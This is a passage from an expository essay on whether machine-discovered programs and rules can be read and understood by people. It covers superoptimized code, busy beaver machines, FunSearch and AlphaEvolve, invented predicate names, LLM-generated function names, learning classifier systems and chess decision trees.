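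Anyone who knows the four instructions can work through them in a minute, so the program is simulatable. But it is hardly decomposable, because "negate d0" describes the third line accurately without explaining why it is there. Massalin called the logic "really convoluted", and Massalin's own explanation misses a case. It states that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 is not zero. For the most negative number a 32-bit register can hold, −2,147,483,648, doubling pushes out the only 1 and leaves d0 at zero. The third instruction still sets the carry to 1, but only because the second instruction left a 1 there. The program is therefore correct for this input for a reason the explanation omits. Massalin's tests ran from −1,024 to 1,024, so they did not include this input.

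These four lines don't look like random noise, which is what some people expect of maximally compressed knowledge. Readers can also get used to them. Massalin noticed that the first two instructions turned up in other results as a way to extract a number's sign, and hoped to compile a list of such idioms. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) lists a shorter sign function for Intel's processors: `cwd`, `neg ax`, `adc dx, dx`. It uses the same trick, and someone who has understood the Motorola version will find it easy.

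Massalin recommended the tool for small sections of code, so that the rest of the program would keep the "logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, combined the technique with a compiler. Programmers who use such a compiler still read ordinary C, and the convoluted version exists only in the machine code.

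In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to search for short sorting routines in machine code. It sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human version took 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it only matched the human 28. One saving came from a step that outputs the smallest of A, B and C. The human version compares all three, while AlphaDev's takes the smaller of A and B. This is correct because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, but the line looks like a bug to a reader who doesn't have that step in mind. Removing redundancy often makes a program harder to check in this way, because the redundant parts let people check each line separately.

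### Ten table entries and 47 million steps

The busy beaver problem, posed by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, shows how little a program's length can reveal about its behaviour. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. A machine with five states has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of a state and the symbol under the machine. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For five states, the problem is to find the most steps a machine can take on a tape of 0s before it stops, excluding machines that never stop.

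Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, left, C |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, B |
| C | write 1, right, D | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 1, left, D |
| E | write 1, right, stop | write 0, left, A |

The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians later worked out that it does arithmetic on a number *x*, stored as a pattern on the tape. If *x* is divisible by 3, the machine replaces it with (5*x* + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it uses (5*x* + 22)/3, and if the remainder is 2, it stops. Starting from 0, *x* becomes 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on until it reaches 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. This rule is far easier to follow than the table, but nothing in the table resembles division by 3. Even with the rule, the obvious way to find out when the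 machine stops is to calculate the numbers one by one.

In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, and a proof checker confirmed every step. There are about 17 trillion possible tables. Most are easy to analyze, but a few remained unsolved for decades. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10<sup>50</sup> steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by watching it run.

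Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this difficulty. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the word "admit". Given any program P, we can write a new one that runs P silently and then outputs "admit". The new program outputs the word exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

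The theorem still allows people to understand a particular program, as the sign function shows, or to settle a question for a limited class of programs, as the busy beaver proof did. Properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it mentions a patient's age, are easy to check. A tool can also give correct answers for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. An auditor can then reject any program the tool can't settle, or insist on a restricted language in which such questions are always decidable. So the theorem rules out a universal auditor, but not a policy of deploying only programs that somebody has understood. A length limit can't replace that policy, because even a program with ten entries can be very difficult to understand.

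### Evolved programs that taught people something

The best evidence that people can learn from evolved code comes from Google DeepMind's FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break this rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each *n*.

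The researchers wrote most of the program. Their loop starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities. Because the loop enforces the rule, its output is a valid cap set whatever the evolved function does. When FunSearch picked programs for the LLM to build on, it favoured high scores and, as a mild form of parsimony pressure, short programs.

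For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. When the researchers read the priority function, they saw that it checked whether the same number appeared at position *i* from the start and position *i* from the end. This gave them the idea of describing the set through reflections, and they simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction.

A second program produced an *admissible set*, a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. This set raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the code treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them handle much larger cases and raise the bound to 2.220.

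So reading the program led to a better result than the program had produced. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim only "a degree of understanding" of the 512 lists, and when they call such programs more interpretable, they are comparing them with a bare listing of the solution. Almost any program would be easier to interpret than 512 rows of digits. The readers were also specialists in the problem who had no deadline and didn't have to vouch for anyone's safety.

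Readability also influenced what Google deployed in its data centres. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, evolved a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines there. The rule is meant to reduce wasted capacity, such as processors left half idle because their machine has run out of memory. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The announcement lists the advantages of human-readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". The technical paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), also called *AlphaEvolve*, gives these advantages as a reason for choosing the rule over a solution based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have made the decisions.

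The rule is short enough to analyse here. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

and higher scores are better. A job that would use 20% of both gives −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) = −2.4. One that would use 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory gives −(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.75. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two favour a balanced fit, because a number plus its reciprocal is smallest when the number is 1. An engineer can therefore predict how the rule will treat a kind of job that nobody has tested, and can see that it needs a special case when *c* or *m* is zero.

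Other results from the same system are less transparent. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and the technical paper prints the changes. They add about 150 lines, with random noise in three places, a clipping threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and a "hallucination loss" that replaces values at random. Comments explain most of the additions, so a programmer can follow each one, but they don't show which additions mattered. This is harmless for the mathematical result, because anyone can check the multiplication method with algebra without reading the code that found it. AlphaEvolve also tuned low-level instructions for graphics processors, which engineers don't normally edit by hand, so readability can't have been much of a reason to deploy those changes. The following year, Google DeepMind (2026) described the system as a core component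 of the company's infrastructure.

### One system, two kinds of program

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, using it in two modes. In *search mode*, each evolved program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. The final solution often comes from a chain of different programs, with early ones making large improvements and later ones making small refinements. In *generalizer mode*, the program must solve the problem for any size *n*, and its score is an average over many sizes.

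Search mode was better at finding good solutions of a particular size, but the mathematicians report that its programs are not easy to interpret. They could still study the solutions themselves. In one problem about probability distributions, the solutions resembled bell curves, and this observation led Terence Tao, one of the four, to a new theorem.

Generalizer mode produced the readable programs. In one test, the task was to stack *n* identical blocks so that the top one sticks out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The researchers disguised the problem by giving AlphaEvolve only a scoring function. Within a couple of iterations it had a correct program, which worked backwards from the top block using running sums. The next version replaced the running sums with a formula. If H<sub>*n*</sub> stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, block *k* (counting from 0) goes at

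½ (H<sub>*n*</sub> − H<sub>*n*−*k*−1</sub>)

For three blocks, the top one sticks out by ½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/12 of a block's width. This is the textbook answer, so the LLM may have recognised the problem despite the disguise. The two versions still show that programs with the same output can differ in what a reader learns from them.

Asking for readable code did not guarantee programs that were easy to analyse. In the Thomson problem, the task is to place *N* electrons on a sphere so that their total energy is as low as possible. Georgiev and colleagues asked for fast, short and readable programs and scored them on values of *N* up to 500. Most of the results placed points uniformly at random and then nudged them for a few steps towards lower energy. Each line is easy to follow, but the mathematicians found it hard to analyse how good the answers would be as *N* grows, because that depends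 on what happens during the nudging. In a related problem, the evolved programs could become long or obscure, and it helped to include hints in the prompt favouring shorter optimisation procedures or less search time.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) also evolved general-purpose generators, for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Each code is built from a pair of polynomials, A and B. A single edit to a generator can express a pattern that applies at every size, such as "use one third of the length as an exponent". Early on, the search settled on a simple pattern, A = B, which let the codes store a lot of information but gave them no meaningful protection. A standard estimating method missed this flaw even after 1.5 million trials. An exact calculation revealed it in under a second, and the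 researchers also proved that every code with A = B has it. The pattern was easy to read, but recognizing the flaw required knowledge of the mathematics.

### Simplifiers, critics and dashboards

Some researchers build readability into the search. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) evolve Python programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. They found that repeated crossover and mutation by an LLM filled the programs with redundant code, so they simplify each new program before adding it to the population. Each program returns a list of features, which a linear regression combines into a prediction. The simplifier first deletes code that can't affect those features. It then drops any feature whose regression weight is below 5% of the largest, along with the code used only to compute it.

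The first step is exact, but the second can change what a program does. A small weight means a small contribution only if the features are on similar scales. A feature that counts buildings in the thousands could have a tiny weight and still contribute a lot.

DiSciPLE also has a critic, which splits the images by land use, scores the program on each category and prompts the LLM to improve the program on the weakest categories. The critic makes the programs more reliable rather than more readable, and might lengthen them by leading the LLM to add special cases. For population density, the evolved programs had 35% lower error than the closest non-interpretable baseline, so readability didn't reduce accuracy on that task. However, the programs call a neural network to find things like roads or buildings in an image. A reader can see that an estimate depends on the area covered by buildings,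 but the code doesn't show what the network classifies as a building.

Another approach is to help people follow the search while it runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve over many months worked out the constraints they needed to specify, often only after seeing early results. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), Liang, He and colleagues asked eight engineers and graduate students to explore a run of 50 programs in an existing viewer. The viewer showed code, scores and family trees, but one participant said none of it helped explain what was going on. An experienced user on the research team routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

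EvoMaestro, the tool they built in response, shows the LLM's description of each change and flags programs that score at least 15% better than their parent. Its chat assistant explains code and attaches notes to particular lines. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs, or ban one from having descendants.

Twelve people then tried each tool for 25 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they gave EvoMaestro an average of 6.20 for understandability and the older viewer 4.65. The median workload score fell from 4.25 to 3.08. The chat assistant was the highest-rated feature, with an average of 6.42.

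These figures measure whether people felt they understood the programs, not whether their explanations were right. A fluent but mistaken explanation could also raise the ratings. Liang and colleagues warn that the generated descriptions may be plausible but incorrect, and that users may miss errors outside their own field. An auditor needs to know what a change does, but a description written by the LLM that made the change mainly conveys what it was meant to do.

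In a longer trial, one of the researchers used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week on a network-routing problem. His first important discovery, made from a list of running times without reading any code, was that the best programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He told the system to keep searching until the time ran out, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

### What the readable programs have in common

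A program's length is only a rough guide to its readability. The sign function has four lines and the busy beaver table ten entries, while FunSearch typically evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. The scheduling rule and the block-stacking program are easy to read mainly because they calculate their answers from a formula, so a reader can work out from the text what they will do with inputs nobody has tried. In the Thomson programs, the answer depends on how a search goes, so a person has to run the program to find out how well it does.

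The parts also need a meaning outside the program. An engineer already knows what free memory is, and a mathematician knows what interchangeable coordinates are. But the carry bit in the sign function means something different after each instruction, so a reader has to work it out line by line. In FunSearch, the human-written loop gave the evolved function a clear job, which made it much easier to interpret than an entire program of the same length would have been.

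Whoever sets up the search partly controls these conditions. Georgiev and colleagues got more general and interpretable programs when they gave AlphaEvolve less data, showing it only its best solutions for small sizes. But some problems have no simple formula, and when one exists, the score may not reward finding it. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, they scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all such grids. Some constructed the tiling directly, while others arrived at it without identifying the principle behind it. Both kinds earned the same score, so the score did not favor the programs that a person could learn from.

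## Names for parts that the system invented

No single name could have described the carry bit in the sign function, because the bit's meaning kept changing. Most parts of a program have a steadier meaning, and programmers record it in a name. The name `sort`, for example, lets a reader skip the lines that do the sorting. A system that writes programs can reuse names from its input, such as the column headings of a hospital's records, but it has no name to reuse for a part it invents.

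### A relation called p1

*Predicate invention* is a rule learner's creation of a new relation that was not in its input. Suppose a learner receives a list of fathers and mothers, along with some examples of grandparents, and returns this definition:

```
p(A,B)  :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and". If Jake is John's father and John is Harry's father, the second rule gives p1(jake, john) and p1(john, harry), and from these the first rule gives p(jake, harry). Whoever asked for the definition knows that p stands for grandparent. But the learner made up p1, so a reader has to work out that it means parent by noticing that it covers both fathers and mothers.

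The invented relation, p1, makes the program shorter. Without it, grandparent takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and great-grandparent takes eight. An ancestor *k* generations back would take 2<sup>*k*</sup> rules, but with p1 three are always enough. The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) compares inventing a relation to writing a new function to reduce duplication or improve readability. The learner reduces duplication without help, but the program becomes more readable only if a reader can work out what p1 means.

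The names that learners generate are only placeholders. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the field, shows one learned program with an invented relation called `inv` and another with an invented relation called `droplasts1`, the program's own name plus a number.

The right name for `p1` depends on what the data describe, so logic alone can't supply it. If `q1` and `q2` replace `father` and `mother`, the same rules could be about travel, with `q1` meaning "has a direct flight to" and `q2` "has a direct train to". Then `p1` is any direct connection, `p` is a journey with one change, and every deduction is still valid.

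### Testing readers on family trees

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017) gave such programs to cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the language of the rules above. Each student saw definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, all under the name p, and answered seven questions about each, such as whether p(bill, bob) is true. The researchers analysed 78 of the 87 participants, leaving out three who didn't finish and six who mostly answered "don't know".

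Some students saw the given relations as `father` and `mother`, others as `q1` and `q2`. For each student, two of the four definitions used `p1`. The researchers also asked each student to suggest a meaningful name for `p`, either before or after the seven questions.

Average scores were higher with `father` and `mother` on all four definitions, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was an estimated 1.55 points out of seven. The invented relation helped with some definitions but not others. It should have helped most with great-grandparent, where it cuts eight rules to three, but the clearest gain there was not statistically significant (about 1.6 points, *p* = 0.09, among students who had `q1` and `q2` and named the relation last).

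Students who named p correctly did much better on the questions:

| Definition | Correct name: students, mean score | Wrong name: students, mean score | No name: students, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28, 6.68 | 46, 5.15 | 4, 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 50, 6.56 | 23, 5.04 | 5, 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 54, 6.76 | 18, 5.78 | 6, 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 32, 5.75 | 39, 3.08 | 7, 2.86 |

Finding the name may not have helped them answer. Students who had to think of a name first did not generally score higher than those who named p last. In a follow-up paper, the same team acknowledged that being able to work through the rules might instead make the relation easier to recognise. The experiment also never gave anyone the name `parent` for p1, so it tested names for the relations in the input and did not show how much a good name for an invented part would help.

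The reader's skill also matters. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly. About a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that students had given p and p1 names before answering, without being told to. Experts can evidently supply a missing name in a three-rule program about families. Harder tests were difficult to arrange because no system at the time could learn deeply structured theories for realistic problems, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out.

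### When learned rules help people and when they harm them

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning. An "ultra-strong" learner must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether a rule learner called Metagol could meet this standard. They disguised the grandparent problem as fictitious chemistry so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about families.

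Of 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of seven on the test questions, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after seeing Metagol's rules. The 21 students who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

This is good evidence that people can apply a rule they could not have found. Guessing may explain part of the jump, since it would have earned about three points and many students with no rule probably chose "don't know" instead. The students also apparently didn't have to interpret an invented relation, because the definition had four rules, the number that grandparent takes without p1.

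Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, where a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A system called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. Human players call this double threat a fork, but the condition is named `win_2_1` in the learned program.

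The researchers turned the rules into explanations made of short texts and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first test was neither very good nor very bad. Half of these practised with the explanations, and half saw only which of two moves was right. For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better on the final test (*p* = 0.028). For wins in three moves they did worse (*p* = 0.005), and for wins in one move there was no significant difference. A student group, with two people practising alone and seven with explanations, was too small to support any conclusions.

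Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule must save effort compared with solving the problem directly, which the one-move rule does not. It must also be small enough to learn. They measure this by the number of programs a learner would have to consider,

*B* = *m*<sup>*n*</sup> · *p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of templates a rule can follow, *p* the number of given relations and *j* the most conditions a rule can have. For the Island Game, *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so *B* is 32<sup>*n*</sup>. The students' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of four rules, or about a million programs. The online participants seemed to manage only two. Winning in three moves takes seven rules, or about 34 billion programs.

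The harm was measured, but this explanation of it is more speculative. The formula assumes that people learn by searching through possible programs, and the researchers confirmed the limits with the same experiments they had used to estimate them. They suggest teaching a long strategy in small pieces, each with a simple goal. A fork would be an obvious first piece, and players who already know the word could skip that lesson.

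### DreamCoder builds a library

Library learning is a synthesizer's practice of storing recurring pieces of its programs as new functions. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** The system searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, such as sorting a list, given a few examples of each. A neural network suggests which functions to try first, and the system prefers programs that are short in its current language.
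2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the programs it found in equivalent forms to expose pieces they have in common. It adds a piece to the library if this makes the library and all the rewritten programs more compact overall.
3. **Dreaming.** It combines library functions at random into new programs and uses these to create practice tasks. It then trains the neural network on solutions to both the practice tasks and the real ones.

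In one case the system had two programs, one that doubled every number in a list and one that subtracted 1 from every number. Both used the same code structure to go through the list, but the way they were written hid the similarity. There were about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite them within the limits that the researchers set. By storing these rewrites compactly, the system found the shared structure in minutes. Programmers call it `map`, a function that applies another function to every item in a list.

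Later functions build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then to find its *n*th largest. With that last function, it could sort a list in five calls, by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

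They also consider the five-call version more interpretable, and it is for someone who knows what the functions do. But DreamCoder stores the functions as nameless expressions, and "*n*th largest" is a human description. Without that description, a reader has to unpack a function four layers deep, which brings back much of the code the library had hidden. In the later *LILO* paper, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) write that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries can take both expertise in the subject and knowledge of lambda calculus, the notation in which it writes programs.

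People already had names for DreamCoder's most impressive functions. It built the basic operations on vectors and a general inverse-square law from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, given only as numerical data. It used the inverse-square law for both gravity and electric force. Physicists recognise these functions at once, but a useful function that nobody had thought of before would be harder to recognise, and the compactness score does not account for whether a person could understand it.

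### LILO asks an LLM for names

LILO, the system that Grand and colleagues built, adds a naming step to this kind of loop. An LLM and a conventional search both look for programs. A tool called Stitch then finds the new function *f* that minimises

|*f*| + Σ<sub>π</sub> |π rewritten with *f*|

where the bars stand for length and the sum runs over all the programs π found so far. One piece that Stitch extracted from text-editing programs was `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. It has nine symbols, so five copies take up 45. Defining it once and calling it five times takes 9 + 5 = 14. Stitch called this function `fn_42`.

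In the naming step, an LLM receives each new function with examples of its use and writes a name and a short description. It gave `fn_42` the name `vowel_regex` (a regex is a pattern for matching text). It could then use this name to interpret later functions, such as one it called `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

Grand and colleagues also measured whether names helped the LLM that wrote the programs. These are the average percentages of test tasks solved, over three runs:

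| Set-up | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| LLM, unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| LLM, named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LLM and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LLM and search, named library | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed functions made the LLM worse on all three kinds of task. On text editing, the average fell by 22.9 points. (The paper's text gives 30.6, which is the gap between the best runs.) Naming the functions recovered 9.7 of those points and 2.3 of the 2.9 points lost on scenes, but none of the loss on drawing. Without the conventional search, the LLM still did better with no library than with a library of named functions.

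The conventional search ignores names. Working alone, it solved 64% of the text-editing tasks with LILO's final library, compared with 22% with the starting functions. So the invented functions were useful, but the LLM had trouble using them when they had names like `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of reading deliberately obscured code. The results varied a lot between runs and come from a model that is now several generations old, so the exact effect of a missing name has probably changed. The experiments also measured solved tasks, not human understanding.

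More recent work still treats naming as unfinished. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) illustrates predicate invention with the even numbers. Given zero and `succ`, which links each number to the next, the example adds `succ2`, which links each number to the one two steps later. The name describes how the relation works and is clear because the relation is simple.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that earlier methods often invented relations with no clear meaning, and proposes that LLMs supply names and definitions. A logic system would check that the proposed rules are consistent and that they explain the examples, and would return any failures to the LLM for revision. The paper describes this as a research programme, not a completed result. It adds that a formal check can't establish that a new concept matches anything in nature.

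Such a check can't verify the name either. If the LLM called p1 "sibling" throughout the grandparent program, the rules would still be consistent and explain every example, and only a reader would notice that the name was wrong.

### Names that promise too much

A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one, because a reader who sees `p1` at least knows there is something to work out. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* explains as identifiers named after what one would like the program to do. McDermott's example was a program whose main loop is called UNDERSTAND. The name assumes that the loop understands something, which the programmer still has to show.

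McDermott proposed calling the loop `G0034` and seeing whether you can still convince yourself or anyone else that `G0034` carries out some part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, should have had a duller name, such as "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Some invented parts are easy to recognize without a meaningful name. A list of the five vowels is still plainly the vowels when it is called `fn_42`, and "father or mother" still means a parent when it is called `p1`. The pneumonia function from the first section shows how a name could mislead. If its author, human or machine, had called the variable `risk` instead of `score`, the line that subtracts 3 for asthma would look like a medical finding that asthma lowers the risk. If the variable were called `G0034`, a reader would have to ask what the number measures, and would find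 that it reflects deaths among patients whom hospitals had already treated.

The test doesn't work the same way for every name. `asthma` refers to a column that hospital staff filled in, and replacing it with `G0035` would destroy information that nobody could recover from the code. The names to distrust are those that summarise what code does or what a calculated number means, and an invented part has only names of this kind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more broadly that people rely mostly on labels to interpret symbolic systems in general.

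LLMs do get such names and descriptions wrong. When Grand and colleagues inspected LILO's drawing library, they found two functions for drawing polygons whose names described the looping, moving and turning in the code but not the shapes it drew. The LLM also correctly described one function as increasing an angle at each step, then reused the idea for a second function, where it was unclear which angle was meant. It described a third as doubling a length that in fact stayed the same. Because the LLM documents functions in order and sees its earlier descriptions, one mistake can spread to everything built on top. The researchers looked at selected examples and did not measure an error rate. But they did find a kind of error that an auditor could easily miss, because the wrong description agreed with the others around it.

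Misleading names affect human readers even in code that people wrote. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked a small group of developers to work out what six methods from real software did. Some saw the original variable names and others saw single letters. For three of the six methods, the original names gave no significant advantage. The researchers attributed this to poor or even misleading names.

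Language models can rely just as heavily on a familiar name. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2023) began Python programs with a line that swapped two standard functions, so that `len` printed text and `print` measured length. The models tended to continue the programs as if the names still had their usual meanings, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong continuation than smaller ones. Current models may well handle this swap correctly, but the result is a reason to hide the old names from a model when it checks a description.

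Grand and colleagues suggest checking generated descriptions automatically, for instance by comparing several attempts. In a stricter version based on McDermott's test, the checker would see the function without its name or comments, write a new description, and compare it with the original. This would probably catch the length that doesn't double. It would not catch a variable called `risk` that measures deaths after treatment, because the code is the same whichever the variable measures, and the mistake is in what someone believes about the data.

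## Learned rules: readable one by one, hard to follow together

A rule can have accurate names throughout and still mislead someone who reads it on its own. Suppose a learning system has written these three rules for a hospital, whose software applies the first one that matches a patient:

1. If the patient has asthma, do not admit.
2. If the patient is 65 or older, admit.
3. Otherwise, do not admit.

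Read alone, the second rule admits everyone aged 65 or over. In the list, it admits only those without asthma, because the first rule has already excluded the rest. Swapping the two rules would reverse the decision for every patient with asthma in that age group, even though the wording of both rules would stay the same. The full condition for the hundredth rule in such a list has a hundred parts, because the 99 conditions above it must fail and its own must hold.

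Other systems settle conflicts by letting every matching rule vote, or by preferring the most specific rule. Rules can also form chains, where one rule's conclusion is another's condition, as `p1` was for `p` in the grandparent program. In all these systems, a reader can't tell from a single rule what the system will do.

### Eight rules in a population of hundreds

*Learning classifier systems* evolve sets of rules in much the same way as genetic programming (GP) evolves programs. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes an early one, published by Holland and Reitman in 1978. Each condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s, where # matches either digit. In this notation, eight rules describe the six-input multiplexer from Langdon's experiments, in which the first two digits select which of the other four to output:

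```
000### -> 0      001### -> 1
01#0## -> 0      01#1## -> 1
10##0# -> 0      10##1# -> 1
11###0 -> 0      11###1 -> 1
```

Someone who sees these eight rules together can work out the pattern. Each matches 8 of the 64 possible inputs, and no two match the same input, so they never conflict.

XCS, a prominent system of this kind, produces a much larger set of rules. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes how XCS maintains a population of rules, evolves them to be general and accurate, and combines the matching rules into a prediction for each possible answer. Stewart Wilson, who introduced XCS in 1995, used a population of 400 rules, counting duplicates, for the six-input task.

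To see how the rules combine, suppose that a right answer earns 1,000 points and a wrong one 0. The input is 001101, so the right answer is 1, and these five rules match (the fitness values are made up):

| Rule | Predicted reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| `001### -> 1` | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| `0#11## -> 1` | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| `0#1### -> 1` | 750 | 0.05 |
| `001### -> 0` | 0 | 0.80 |
| `#01### -> 0` | 250 | 0.05 |

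Fitness reflects how accurate a rule's predictions have been compared with those of its rivals. XCS uses it as a weight, so the prediction for each answer is

Σ (fitness × predicted reward) / Σ fitness

This gives (900 + 300 + 37.5) / 1.25 = 990 for answer 1 and about 15 for answer 0, so XCS chooses 1.

Only the first rule in the table is one of the eight. XCS keeps `001### -> 0`, which is always wrong, because it selects for accurate predictions and this rule reliably predicts a reward of zero. `0#11## -> 1` is always right, but two of the eight rules cover every input it matches. `0#1### -> 1` is wrong a quarter of the time. A reader could easily mistake it for part of the solution, since only the numbers attached to it and to competing rules show how little influence it has.

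The 20-input version of the task needs 32 rules, but in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (2014), a simplified relative of XCS needed a population of 2,000 ordinary rules to find the pattern reliably.

*Rule compaction* shrinks the population of rules after training. A simple method keeps the accurate rule that covers the most training cases, sets those cases aside and repeats until no cases are left. It then drops any rule the others make unnecessary. On the six-input task, this can recover the eight rules if the population contains them. Wilson later applied a compaction method to rules learned from breast cancer data, and the rule sets became much smaller but stayed about as accurate on new cases.

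A large population of rules is hard to follow as a whole, even in systems that researchers often describe as transparent by design. *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (2022) notes that large populations often help training, and that most compaction methods, which shrink them, work only for classification. Like the pruning of evolved programs, compaction can also remove a rule that matters only for cases missing from the training data.

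Without compaction, the rule sets are far too long to study. In *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025), UCS, a relative of XCS, ended with averages of 536, 1,754 and 1,578 rules on three of the datasets. The paper argues that the rules remain interpretable because only a few match each case. That makes a single decision easier to follow, but an auditor who wants to predict decisions about other patients needs the other rules too.

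### Correct chess trees that experts could not understand

Chess endings are a good test of whether correct rules are also readable, because a computer can work out the true result of every position. Donald Michie, who proposed the "ultra-strong" standard for machine learning, studied them with ID3, Ross Quinlan's program that learns decision trees from examples. The computer scientist Brian Gaines reports that Michie found one such tree to be completely correct but incomprehensible to chess experts.

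Michie explained such failures with the idea of a *human window*. A table of every position's result takes far more memory than a person has, while a short program that searches through future moves takes far more calculation than a person can do. The window is the range in between, where a person can both remember the rules and apply them.

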